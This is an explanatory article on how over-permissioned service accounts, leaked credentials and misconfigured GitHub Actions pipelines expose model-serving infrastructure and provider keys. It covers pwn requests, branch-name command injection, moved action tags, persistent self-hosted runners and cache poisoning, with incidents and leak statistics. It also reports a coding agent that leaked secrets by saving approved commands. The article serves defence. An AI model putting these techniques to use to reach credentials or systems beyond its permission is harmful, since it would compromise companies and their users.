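# Over-permissioned service accounts and misconfigured CI/CD as access paths to model-serving infrastructure

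## From code to running model: the identities involved

A service account is an identity that a program, rather than a person, uses to access other systems. A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline automatically builds, tests, publishes and deploys software when its code changes. Companies that offer AI models rely on pipelines to put new versions into service, and on service accounts to let machines fetch the model, run it and pass users' questions to it.

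Service accounts and CI/CD pipelines are both easy to set up badly. A service account is over-permissioned when it holds permissions that its task does not need, and a misconfigured pipeline may let an outsider run code with the company's permissions. Either fault can give an intruder access to the model-serving infrastructure, which consists of the systems that load a trained model and answer requests to it, along with their storage, clusters and gateways. An intruder who gets in this way needs only the credentials of one identity to do whatever that identity is allowed to do, without defeating the model's safeguards or breaking any encryption.

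### How a model gets into service

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for its customers. It has adapted a freely downloadable model to its own products and runs that model on rented machines. It sends the hardest questions to larger models from outside providers, which charge per request.

The chatbot's code sits in a repository, which stores every version of its files. When a developer merges a change, a pipeline job starts on a machine called a runner. A workflow file in the same repository specifies what the job runs, which event triggers it and which permissions it has. The job tests the code and packs it with the software libraries it needs into a container image, a bundle that runs the same way on any suitable machine. It then uploads the image to an image registry, from which servers download it. According to Mitiga's *Inside the AI Supply Chain* (2026), AI projects use GitHub Actions,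 the pipeline service of the code host GitHub, throughout a model's life, from data preparation and training to deployment on the servers that answer requests.

The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are usually stored separately because they can fill many gigabytes. In *Scalable AI starts with storage*, Weinmeister (2025) recommends keeping them in a bucket, a named store for files in the cloud, apart from both the code and the image. Several services can then use one copy, and the company can replace the model without rebuilding the image. Copying the weights into the image still suits small models and quick prototypes. The separation matters for security because two stores now determine what users get, and each has its own list of who may write to it.

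To put a new version into service, the pipeline job takes on a deploy role, a cloud identity with permission to change what runs in production. It uses this role to run the new image on the inference cluster, a group of machines that software manages as one. That software is typically Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and stops containers in pods, small groups that run together.

A new pod starts without the model's weights. In KServe, a platform for serving models on Kubernetes, a helper container runs first and downloads the model files to a local directory for the model server. Other set-ups mount the bucket as a local folder, or stream the weights from it directly into the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. Unless the bucket is public, the pod needs a credential to read from it, which it gets through its serving account.

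A model gateway sits in front of all this. It is a server that forwards requests to several model providers and holds the keys to all of them. LiteLLM, a self-hosted gateway, gives applications one address for more than 100 providers. Each user, team or project receives a virtual key with its own list of models, budget and rate limit, and the gateway records the cost of every request. The gateway also has a master key, which, according to LiteLLM's *Production rollout*, should be kept in a secret manager and never in an application. A thief with the gateway's own credentials can spend from every provider account the company has, rather than only the budget attached to one virtual key.

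### Permissions and credentials

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is any entity, whether a person or a program, that can hold such grants. A permission is one particular form of access, so permission to read a file is separate from permission to write to it.

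Google Cloud still uses most of these words. Its roles are collections of permissions, and its policies record which principals hold which roles on a resource such as a bucket. The system refuses a request if the principal lacks the permission that the action requires. In Amazon's cloud, a role is instead an identity that a program can take on temporarily, and "deploy role" follows that usage.

Programs authenticate with secrets and tokens. A token is a string that a program sends with a request to prove its identity. A secret is a password, key or token stored for programs to use. When a pod presents a service account token to Kubernetes, the cluster checks the token's signature, expiry time and intended recipient, and whether the objects it names still exist. A stolen token can pass all of these checks while it remains valid. Such credentials are called bearer tokens because anyone who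 holds them can use them.

KServe's *Deploy InferenceService with a saved model on Google Cloud Storage (GCS)* combines all these parts in one example. An operator creates a key file for a Google Cloud service account, stores the file as a secret in the cluster, attaches the secret to a second service account inside the cluster, and names that second account in the model's configuration. The model server can then read a private bucket. Anyone else who reads the secret can also read the bucket and use any other permissions the cloud account has.

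### How a service account differs from a person's

An employee typically signs in with a password and then confirms the attempt on a phone, but a program has no phone. Google Cloud service accounts also have no password and cannot sign in through a browser, and anyone who has a service account key can use it without authenticating first. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, said of machines in general that multifactor authentication is vastly different for them than for people, in GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats*.

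Companies have a routine for updating or closing an employee's account when the employee changes department or resigns, but a service account belongs to no particular employee, so no resignation triggers its removal. Google Cloud also warns against letting several applications share one account. If one of them shuts down, nobody can be sure that the account can be deleted safely, and the audit log identifies the account but not the application that used it. Permissions also accumulate, because developers add access for each new feature and forget to remove the old access. *OWASP NHI Top 10* (The Hacker News, 2025) covers a list of risks that the Open Web Application Security Project compiled for "non-human identities", a term that includes service accounts, API keys and other machine credentials.

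Before version 1.24, Kubernetes automatically created a permanent token for each service account. Since version 1.22, pods have received short-lived tokens that renew automatically, although administrators can still create tokens that never expire, against the project's advice. A long-lived credential in a current cluster was therefore usually created deliberately or left over from an older version.

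The most important difference is that a service account is a resource as well as a principal. It holds permissions, and other identities can hold permissions over it. In Google Cloud's example, a user who is allowed to edit a pipeline or log in to a machine that has a service account attached can act with the account's permissions, even though no administrator granted them to the user. Saltzer and Schroeder had already described this difficulty using a hypothetical user: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering that requires checking whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change the list of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on.

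### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This is one of eight design principles in their paper. Saltzer had drawn up five the year before from his work on Multics, an early multi-user system, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012). Their main argument for least privilege was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because only the few programs that held a misused privilege need auditing.

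The rule has changed little. NIST's *least privilege* entry applies it to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", and NCSC New Zealand, in its *Minimum Cyber Security Standards* (2025), asks government organisations to apply it to applications and processes too. Current usage adds a time limit, so an identity keeps a permission only as long as the task lasts.

Least privilege can be hard to follow. Google Cloud acknowledges that when developers first deploy an application, they may not know which permissions it needs and so grant too many. Saltzer and Schroeder described their design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. In their view, a violation is a reason to look closely at a design, but the designer may conclude that it does no harm.

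### What the chatbot's identities need

The chatbot involves five identities and eight resources. The table gives the permissions each identity needs for its daily work, and a dash means none.

| Resource | Developer | Pipeline job | Deploy role | Serving account | Gateway account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | read; propose changes and merge them after review | read | – | – | – |
| Pipeline secrets | – | read those its step uses | – | – | – |
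| Image registry | – | upload new images | read | read | – |
| Chatbot's model bucket | – | – | read | read | – |
| Another team's model bucket | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cluster | – | – | update the chatbot's deployment | – | – |
| Gateway key store | – | – | – | – | read |
| Request logs | – | – | – | – | add entries |

Only 11 of the 40 combinations need any permission. None of the five identities writes to a model bucket, because a separate release job with its own identity supplies new weights. The deploy role has read access to the bucket, following Weinmeister, who recommends giving production deployment accounts read-only access to production models. The serving account runs inside the cluster but does not manage it, so it needs no permission over it. Developers sometimes need to inspect the logs or the cluster to find a fault, and temporary access suits this better than standing access.

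Storage roles can be narrow enough to match the table. Google Cloud's *IAM roles for Cloud Storage* lists objectCreator, which lets its holder create files but not view, delete or overwrite them. If the company keeps its request logs in a bucket, this role lets the gateway add entries without giving it access to past conversations. The role is not enough for a gateway whose administration page displays old requests, as LiteLLM's does, because that gateway also needs to read its logs.

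Published instructions often recommend broader permissions. Google Cloud's *Accelerate model loading on GKE with Run:ai Model Streamer* explains how to load weights quickly into vLLM, an open-source model server. The guide assumes the weights are already in a storage bucket, so the server only needs to read them. Yet its instructions give the serving account the objectUser role, which also allows writing and deleting, instead of objectViewer, which allows only viewing and listing. Seldon is another serving platform, and its *storage initializers* page names Storage Object Admin, which gives full control of the files, as the permission for accessing the model bucket.

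In the oddest case, Google's *Deploy Multihost TPU vLLM Inferencing with Ray on GKE* gives an account named tpu-reader-sa that same full-control role under the heading "Grant Bucket Read permissions". The account needs write access because the walkthrough uses it both for the servers and for a one-off job that downloads the model into the bucket. The servers keep the role after the job finishes. They mount the bucket as a read-only folder, but this blocks writes only through that folder and doesn't reduce the account's permissions.

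The walkthrough also links the account to the default service account of the cluster's default namespace (a namespace is a partition of a cluster). Kubernetes assigns that default account to every pod in the namespace that doesn't specify another, so any unrelated program later started there under that account can overwrite the model. A second service account for the download job would have avoided this. These are tutorials, and they don't show how many companies run production systems with such a permission gap (the difference between what an identity is allowed to do and what it does).

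### What an intruder may want

Attackers have four main targets on this path: computing capacity, the model weights, the users' data in requests and logs, and the power to change what the company serves. The computing capacity consists of the GPUs in the cluster and the provider accounts behind the gateway, which thieves use to run models at the victim's expense (LLMjacking). Mitiga lists some overlapping possible consequences of a compromised workflow for an AI project: stolen proprietary models, tampered training data, and "millions in unauthorized cloud spend".

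Even if each identity has only the permissions in the table, an attacker can still gain something by stealing it. The gateway account gives access to provider keys and the conversations passing through the gateway. The serving account can be used to copy the weights, and the deploy role to replace the running chatbot or start other work on the GPUs. A developer's account can change the code, but only with a reviewer's approval. With these limits, none of the five identities can directly reach anything else, such as the other team's model.

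Saltzer and Schroeder noted that an intruder can sabotage information without being able to see it. For example, the pipeline job has no permission to read the weights or the customers' conversations, but an intruder who controls it can upload an altered image. Once the cluster runs that image, the intruder's code has the serving account's access to the weights and receives every question customers put to the company's own model.

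## How credentials leak and why they keep working

Keys and tokens often leak because people copy them into places where others can read them. Suppose a developer of the chatbot pastes a model provider's key into a test script, then uploads the script to a public repository. Anyone who reads the script can now run models on the company's account. Deleting the line doesn't help, because the provider still accepts the key. The harm from leaks depends on how often they happen and how long each leaked credential keeps working.

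### Where credentials escape

Keys are often stored in configuration files, and AI tools have added new kinds of these files. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and its settings files often hold the keys to those tools. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked when tested. The report attributes the problem partly to official set-up guides that show keys written directly into the file.

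Coding agents can leak secrets too. A developer may approve a command that contains a password and tell the agent not to ask again. The agent saves the approved command with the password in it, and the password can then reach the repository along with the code. Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets leaked this way by one agent, Claude Code, in 1,994 public repositories.

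Many data scientists work in notebooks, which store code together with its output, so a key can leak from either. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, describes keys that the AI company LangChain had left in notebooks, scripts and settings files. Some of the keys carried permission to manage the company's whole account on its own monitoring service. Secrets also leak through logs, because a pipeline job that prints its settings for troubleshooting prints any secrets among them.

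A container image consists of layers, roughly one per build step. If one step copies in a key file and a later step deletes it, the earlier layer still contains the key, and everyone who downloads the image gets it. GitGuardian looked for image registries and self-hosted GitLab code servers that had been left open to the internet by mistake. Those it found held 80,000 secrets, about 10,000 of which worked. Images held fewer secrets than repositories, but 15% of the secrets in images worked, compared with 12% in repositories.

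A build can publish a secret that never appears in the public source code. Website pipelines usually merge many scripts into one file, and a badly configured build writes the job's secrets into that file. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria et al., 2026) analysed recordings of 10 million websites loading in a browser and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. Most exposures were in JavaScript files, and 62% of those were in merged files, where a scanner that reads only the repository would miss them.

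Developers are less careful with secrets in private repositories and internal tools. According to GitGuardian, 32.2% of internal repositories contain at least one secret, against 5.6% of public ones, and 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 arose entirely in chat, ticketing and documentation tools. The internal figures presumably come from the company's customers, who may not be typical. Reading these secrets requires internal access, but one compromised employee account is often enough.

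Malware steals credentials that nobody has published. An infostealer copies saved passwords, login cookies and key files from a laptop and sends them to its operator. A malicious software package can do the same on any machine that installs it, because package managers often run a package's installation script automatically. Shai-Hulud 2, a campaign of late 2025, spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. GitGuardian rescanned the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Of the machines, 59% were pipeline runners rather than personal computers.

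### Why deleting a key is not enough

Git, the software behind most code repositories, records each change as a commit. Replacing a key with a placeholder adds a new commit but leaves the earlier one, where anyone can still find the key. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* reports that this replacement was the most common attempted fix among developers who had leaked secrets on the code hosts GitLab and Bitbucket. Developers had tried it in 33% of the repositories with live secrets and had done nothing in 63.7%.

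In 2.3% of cases the developer deleted the repository or made it private, which doesn't remove copies that others have already made. In 0.9% the developer rewrote the history to remove the commit. Even then, the hosting service keeps the old commit, and anyone who knows its identifier can open it. On GitHub the identifiers are easy to get because a public archive logs every public commit. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov searched that archive for commits that developers had tried to erase since 2020 and found secrets that earned $25,000 in rewards from the affected companies.

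Credentials can also leak through forks, which are copies of a repository under another account. Wiz found a token in a deleted fork that gave access to the weights of about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a site where companies store and share models. Wiz didn't have permission to name the owner, which was one of the leading AI companies.

Scanners also copy exposed keys quickly. Truffle Security planted one decoy key for Amazon's cloud (AWS) on each of three code hosts, set to trigger an alert when someone tried it. The GitHub key drew 43 attempts within an hour, the GitLab key two, and the Bitbucket key none in 48 hours. The test used only one key per site, but a plausible explanation is that GitHub publishes a live feed of new commits that scanners can follow, and the other two don't. The company estimates that a developer who exposes a key on GitHub has about five minutes before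 a scanner picks it up.

Only revocation makes all these copies worthless at once, because the service that issued the key stops accepting it.

### How many leak

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, about 4.5% of the total and 81% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells software that finds secrets and manages machine identities, so it has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. It looks for known key formats and uses machine learning to recognise passwords and other secrets that have no fixed format. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes the previous year's figure as a vendor measurement, not a census, because it depends on what the detectors cover and how they count duplicates. The counts also don't show whether the secrets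 worked or whether anyone misused them.

The totals for 2024 are uncertain. GitGuardian originally reported 23.8 million secrets for that year, but its new growth rate implies only about 21.4 million, presumably because it has since rerun its older data through a stricter filter for false alarms. GitHub put the number at more than 39 million. Part of the 81% growth in AI secrets may also reflect better recognition. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and says that secrets it might once have filed as generic now count towards a particular provider.

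The report's figures on AI-written code are slightly inconsistent. It puts the 2025 secret-leak rate for commits co-written by Claude Code at 3.2%, about twice the overall rate. But it lists the worst month as 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%, and a year's average can't be higher than its worst month. The trend is probably more useful than either number. By December the rate had dropped to 13 per 1,000, the same as for people.

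Since February 2024, GitHub's push protection has by default stopped uploads containing a recognised secret from reaching public repositories, unless the developer overrides it. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) estimates that this roughly halves the leak rate for the types of secret it covers. Truffle sells a competing scanner, which makes an estimate in GitHub's favour more believable. However, 51.8% of the working credentials in its study were of types that the default settings don't block. These include Google's keys for its Gemini models. They begin with the same characters as its Maps keys, which are supposed to appear in web pages, so a filter can't distinguish the two.

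The largest group of working credentials in that study (69,041) was key material for Google Cloud service accounts. Push protection covers these keys, but it does nothing about those that leaked before it existed, and developers can bypass it. KServe's example relies on the same kind of key file.

Wiz, which sells cloud security software, searched for secrets leaked by companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. It excluded the few with no GitHub presence and found working secrets from 65% of the rest, or roughly 30 companies. The search was much more thorough than a routine scan and covered old commits, deleted forks, workflow logs and employees' personal repositories. The 65% is a share of companies, so one minor token in an employee's hobby project counts as much as a production key. Wiz had no comparison group, so the result doesn't show whether AI companies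 leak secrets more often than others. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either never reached the company or got no reply.

### How long they keep working

Several studies have retested leaked credentials. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* did this for Amazon keys in August 2026. The other rows in the table come from studies already described.

| Study | What it retested | Time passed | Still working |
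|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | Secrets from public GitHub that worked in 2022 | 3 to 4 years | just over 64% |
| Truffle Security | 10,616 AWS keys from many public sources | up to 4 years | 88% |
| Truffle Security | 22,000 secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, after warnings | 6 months | 80.9% |
| Demir and colleagues | 1,175 keys on websites, after warnings | 14 days | 74% |
| Demir and colleagues | The same keys | 172 days | 56% |

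All of these studies started with credentials that worked when the researchers first tested them. A key that its owner revoked within ten minutes never entered the sample, so the average leaked key has a shorter life than the table suggests. GitGuardian's headline that 64% of secrets leaked in 2022 remain valid omits that the figure covers only secrets that worked when first tested. Truffle's collection of 543,699 credentials has a related bias. Half of them had been public for more than 784 days, but the collection includes only credentials that still worked, so long-lived ones are overrepresented.

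Even so, the remaining keys stop working only gradually. Nearly 70% of GitGuardian's 2022 group still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% did a year later, which means fewer than one in ten of the remaining keys stopped working in that year.

The study by Demir and colleagues is the most informative about why leaked keys keep working. The researchers are at three universities and do not sell a scanner, though they used Truffle's open-source one. Within two weeks of their warnings, the number of keys visible on the websites had fallen by half, but the number that worked had fallen by only 26%. Some owners may have thought removing the key was enough, while others may have used it elsewhere and been afraid of breaking something. The number of visible keys later rose again, which the researchers attribute to accidental re-exposure.

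GitGuardian's risk models rate about 10% of valid secrets as inherently low-impact, such as tokens for test environments, but 768 of the AWS keys gave full control of a company's account. GitHub Apps are identities through which programs act on repositories. In September 2026 GitGuardian also reported that 474 leaked GitHub App keys still worked, some with administrator access (Mascellino, 2026, *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*).

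One such key belonged to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Truffle Security's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* reports that in May 2026 the key's holder could read all the source code in one of the agency's GitHub organisations and register new runners there. An intruder could have registered their own machine as a runner, and any workflow set to use such runners might then have sent it a job, along with the job's secrets and deployment credentials. The key was revoked within 24 hours of Truffle's test, but other credentials from the leak still worked.

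The issuer of a key can revoke it without waiting for the owner. GitHub passes many of the secrets it finds to their issuers, but doesn't require them to act. AWS says it notifies customers and may apply a quarantine policy that blocks certain actions (ITPro, *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed*). A quarantined key still authenticates, and *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the policy still allows many actions. Issuers have an understandable reason to hesitate, since revoking a key that runs a customer's production system takes the system down. Some revoke credentials anyway, as PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, did for the publishing tokens of projects affected by a campaign that planted workflows to steal them (PyPI, 2025). Truffle Security's *The Dig* describes a programme, announced in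 late 2026, to get issuers to revoke the 1.4 million live secrets the company tracks.

### Leak rate multiplied by lifetime

The average number of a company's leaked credentials that work at any moment equals the number that leak per year multiplied by the average time, in years, that each keeps working after it leaks. Scanners and push protection reduce the number that leak, while revocation and expiry dates shorten the time they keep working.

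Suppose the chatbot's company leaks four credentials a year, at random moments in their lives, and never notices. If they are keys valid for a year, each has on average six months left when it leaks. The four keys then work for a total of about two years after leaking, so about two leaked keys work at any given time. If they are tokens valid for an hour, each has on average 30 minutes left. The four tokens then work for a total of about two hours, which is 8,760 times less than the keys and a far larger reduction than any scanner could achieve by preventing leaks.

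The token's advantage depends on how soon a thief finds the credential. A day after the leak, the thief can almost certainly use a year-long key but can't use the token. A scanner that arrives within five minutes will find 55 out of 60 tokens still working. The advantage also shrinks if the leak repeats. A faulty pipeline that prints its token in a public log on every run, 20 times a day, leaks 7,300 tokens a year. A thief who keeps collecting them gets 3,650 hours of access in total.

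Short-lived credentials lose most of their benefit while malware is running on the machine, because it can steal each new token as it arrives. If an infostealer stays on a developer's laptop for 30 days, the thief has access for those 30 days whether it steals short-lived tokens or a long-lived key. Once the malware is removed, the last stolen token expires within the hour, while a stolen key may work for another 11 months unless someone revokes it. That is still a strong argument for short-lived credentials, provided the thief hasn't used a token to create a longer-lived credential.

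Kubernetes pods already receive such tokens by default. Pipelines can get them through federated sign-in, where a job exchanges a signed statement about its identity for a short-lived cloud credential.

### Partial rotation and stolen logins

Rotating a credential means issuing a new one, moving every program over to it and revoking the old one. Finding every program that uses the old credential is the hard part. In the Shai-Hulud 2 data, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, and GitGuardian notes that companies also copy credentials into build systems, container images and other teams' repositories. Many companies put off rotation for fear of breaking something.

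Rotating only some of the credentials can leave an intruder in place. If even one surviving credential can read the company's secret store, the intruder can use it to collect the replacements. On 1 March 2026, Aqua Security, which makes the widely used security scanner Trivy, revoked the credentials of the automation identities it knew an intruder had compromised. According to Vectra AI, which sells attack-detection software, a token from that same period was used in malicious activity on 19 March, and a service account that nobody had suspected was used on 22 March. LiteLLM's troubles that year also involved an unrevoked key.

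Employees' logins have a similar weakness, even with a second factor. After an employee signs in with a password and phone, the website gives the browser a session token, usually in a cookie, so the employee doesn't have to sign in again for every page. If an infostealer copies the cookie, the thief can load it into another browser and be logged in without the password or phone, unless the website checks which device is using it. Changing the password may not shut the thief out, because some services leave existing sessions active and an administrator has to end them separately.

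Developers also create long-lived tokens so that scripts can act for them. The working credentials from Shai-Hulud 2 included 581 GitHub personal access tokens, which let a program use a person's account without a second factor.

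## How a misconfigured pipeline gives its permissions to outsiders

An outsider can use a company's credentials without stealing them if the company's pipeline runs code that the outsider wrote. Code inside a job can use any access the job has, and anyone can propose changes to a public repository. GitHub Actions is the main case because so many projects use it. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, reports that GitHub Actions ran 71 million jobs a day after GitHub rebuilt the service's backend, and that many of its early defaults favoured ease of use over security.

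### What a job receives

A job typically gets a copy of the repository's code, a pipeline token for that repository, the secrets listed in its workflow file, and a runner to work on. It can usually also restore a cache of files that earlier jobs saved so that later jobs don't have to download them.

Every program in the job shares these things, including any package that a build step installs. ChainDrop, a self-spreading npm package of August 2026, read secrets directly from the runner's memory, so it didn't matter that GitHub masks them in logs. It also ran in the pipeline of the open-source project Backstage. StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* reports no confirmed loss of credentials there, because the affected workflows had no repository secrets. (StepSecurity sells security tools for pipelines.)

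The event that starts a job determines whose code the job runs and what access that code gets. An outsider usually changes the code in a fork of a public repository and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the original. The table shows what a job receives under five common events.

| Event | Who can cause it in a public repository | Source of the workflow file | Pipeline token | Secrets |
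|---|---|---|---|---|
| push | people with write access | the pushed commit | as configured | yes |
| pull_request, from a fork | anyone | the proposed change | read-only | no |
| pull_request_target | anyone | the project's default branch | as configured | yes |
| issue_comment | anyone who can comment | the project's default branch | as configured | yes |
| workflow_run | whoever started the workflow before it | the project's default branch | as configured | yes |

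Under pull_request, the workflow file comes from the proposed change, so a stranger can rewrite the job's instructions. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* gives this as the reason such jobs get a read-only token and no other secrets. The restriction also prevents a job from labelling a stranger's pull request or commenting on it, so GitHub added pull_request_target in 2020. It takes the workflow file from the project's default branch and gives the job the project's secrets. A stranger can start the job but can't control it, as long as the job runs only the project's own code.

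### Privileged jobs that run a stranger's code

Projects lose this protection when they use pull_request_target to test a stranger's change with a secret, such as the password to a private package registry. The workflow's author sets the checkout step, which copies code to the runner, to fetch the proposed version instead of the project's own. Fetching the code is harmless by itself, but the next step builds or tests it, using a build script, configuration file or dependency that the stranger may have changed. Any commands the stranger added then run with the project's secrets and token. GitHub's security researchers described this fault in 2021 and called it a "pwn request".

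If the chatbot's repository were public and the workflow that builds its image had this fault, any GitHub user could put an altered image into the registry.

Most tests need no secrets and can run on the ordinary pull_request event. When a project needs to handle an outsider's code and also use secrets, GitHub recommends splitting the work into one job that handles the code without secrets and another that has the secrets and treats the first job's output as untrusted data.

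GitHub has also made this mistake harder to make. In June, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its checkout action, which refuses to fetch a fork's pull request in these privileged jobs unless the workflow's author sets an option with "unsafe" in its name. The company announced that older supported versions would get the same change on 16 July. Workflows that specified only a major version, such as "version 4", would receive it automatically, but those that specified an exact commit, as security advice usually recommends, needed a separate upgrade.

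According to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), the company will block the `pull_request_target` event by default in all public repositories from 2 December 2026, unless the owner's policy explicitly allows it. GitHub had planned this for 2 November. Private repositories keep the old behaviour. Strangers can't see those, but an employee or contractor who can read a private repository can often fork it and open a pull request.

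Blocking one trigger event doesn't remove the fault from workflows that start on others. In August 2026, the release workflow for the npm package @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen started when someone wrote a certain comment on a pull request. The workflow didn't check who had written the comment, and it published the code from the pull request instead of the project's own. An outsider opened two pull requests, wrote the comments, and released ten malicious versions in about 20 minutes. StepSecurity notes that the attacker didn't need a stolen password or token, because the workflow signed in to npm with its own identity.

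That workflow used issue_comment, which neither the new checkout action nor the default policy covers. Checking the commenter's role would have stopped the attack. An organisation can also decide centrally who may start workflows and with which events, using policies that GitHub (2026) introduced in June. This reduces the risk from a single badly written workflow file.

### Text that turns into a command

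A workflow can insert text from a pull request into a command, for instance to print the name of the proposed branch in the log. GitHub inserts the text before the shell (the program that executes commands) reads the line. If the branch name contains shell syntax, the shell runs part of the name as a command. An outsider can therefore run a command by opening a pull request from a branch with such a name, even if nobody at the project accepts or reads the request.

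The outsider then has everything the job has, as in a pwn request. In December 2024, attackers used a branch name this way against Ultralytics, which makes a popular computer vision library. According to Houwing, they gained control of a job and altered the project's cache. The project's release workflow restored that cache and built two releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers uploaded two more with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

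To fix this, GitHub recommends storing the text in a variable that the script reads, or passing it as an argument to an action (a reusable pipeline step). The shell then treats the branch name as data rather than as part of a command, whatever characters it contains. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) adds that the company's code scanner, CodeQL, can detect vulnerabilities in workflows and is free for public repositories.

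### A pipeline token with write access

An outsider who takes over a test job may find no secrets in it, but the job always has a pipeline token. If that token has write access, the outsider can use it to change the repository.

In the early years of GitHub Actions, every workflow's token could read and write almost everything in its repository. Workflows could also approve pull requests, which satisfied rules requiring an approval for each change. In 2022 GitHub added a setting to prevent this but left approvals enabled to avoid breaking existing workflows. In February 2023 it made the token read-only by default, but only for new organisations and repositories. An older repository may therefore still give write access to every job whose workflow doesn't limit the token's permissions.

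Owners can fix this by making read access the default and granting more access only to the jobs that need it. In GitHub's example, the workflow for a job that handles stale issues grants permission to write to issues and pull requests, and nothing else. The chatbot's pipeline job only reads its repository, so it needs no write permission there.

This setting costs little and every project can use it, but it limits only the token. The job can still read its secrets.

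### Actions that change after review

Projects rarely write all their pipeline steps themselves. GitHub's Marketplace lists more than 30,000 actions, and a workflow usually refers to one by a tag, a label such as "v4" that points to a commit. The action's owner, or anyone who takes over its repository, can move the tag to a different commit at any time. The new code then runs in other people's pipelines with access to their secrets, even though nothing in their own repositories has changed.

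This happened in March 2025 to tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it. Houwing traces the attack to an earlier compromise of another action, reviewdog/action-setup, which most likely exposed the access token of the tj-actions bot account. The attackers moved the version tags to a commit that copied secrets from the runner's memory into the job's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. Only projects that ran the action while the tags pointed to the malicious commit were at risk, and hundreds of repositories are known to have leaked secrets.

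A tag can be moved to different code, so a workflow can instead refer to an action by the full identifier of a commit. Git calculates this identifier from the commit's contents, so the owner can't attach it to different code. But people can't easily tell from the identifier which version it stands for or where it came from. In 2023 the company Chainguard showed that a workflow can refer to a commit in someone's fork as if it belonged to the original action. GitHub therefore advises checking that the commit comes from the action's own repository. Even when a workflow uses only commit identifiers, the actions it calls may refer to other actions by tag, and those tags can be moved.

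GitHub (2026) made lockfiles generally available in October. A lockfile records the exact commit of each action in a workflow, including actions nested inside other actions. The workflow keeps its readable tags, but GitHub runs the recorded commits even if the tags later point to different ones. Administrators can require lockfiles across an organisation.

Locking an action to an exact commit can lock in malicious code, so GitHub (2026) advises developers to review the action first. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for tracking dependencies, also sends no vulnerability alerts for actions that a workflow identifies by commit, so a project can keep running a version with a known flaw. Locking still seems worthwhile for jobs that hold deployment secrets, provided that someone keeps the versions up to date.

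### Runners that outlast the job

GitHub's own runners are isolated virtual machines that are deleted after one job. A company can also register its own machine, called a self-hosted runner. AI projects have a particular reason to do this, because many model tests need GPUs and the team may already have GPU servers. A self-hosted runner may stay in use for months, so if a malicious job leaves a program on it, that program can monitor later jobs and steal their secrets.

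GitHub advises against self-hosted runners for almost all public repositories, since any user could open a pull request and compromise the machine. It urges caution in private repositories too, because anyone who can read and fork the code may be able to do the same. If an organisation shares one runner among many repositories, a job from a neglected test project may run on the same machine as the job that deploys its chatbot.

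In January 2024, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan disclosed that they had taken over a self-hosted runner belonging to PyTorch, the open-source framework behind many AI models. The project required approval only for jobs from first-time contributors, so they first submitted a typo fix. After PyTorch accepted it, their next pull request ran on the project's machine without approval. They kept their access after the job ended and collected credentials from later jobs. Those credentials would have let them tamper with PyTorch's releases. PyTorch has since fixed the problem.

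*Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that uses stolen tokens to plant workflows in repositories. On 19 October 2026, one version of the attackers' tool began adding a job for self-hosted runners. The job searched the machine for 31 formats of token, including keys for Anthropic, Hugging Face and NVIDIA, as well as the machine's own cloud credentials and a Kubernetes service account token. If the runner is a pod in the inference cluster, the Kubernetes token may let the thief control other parts of the cluster. The job had several bugs, and it failed to collect tokens for Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

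A company that needs its own runners can register each one for a single job, after which GitHub removes it automatically. The company must also start every job from a clean disk, because reused hardware can expose files from the previous job. This can be slow on a GPU machine, since the job may have to download many gigabytes of weights again. Using separate groups of runners for separate repositories is faster, but it only limits how far a break-in spreads.

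### Caches shared by weak and powerful jobs

In 2024, Khan showed that an intruder could alter the cache through a job with a read-only token, no secrets and a GitHub-hosted runner. Most developers had assumed that such a job was no use to an intruder. Jobs triggered by pull_request_target used to share a writable cache with the other jobs on the default branch, so an intruder could save altered files there and wait for a more privileged job to restore and run them.

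In December 2025 Khan used this method against Angular, Google's framework for building websites. His write-up, *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (adnanthekhan), begins with a test workflow in one of the project's supporting repositories. The workflow printed every pull request's branch name in the unsafe way, so he could run code in it. The job had no secrets, and its token was read-only.

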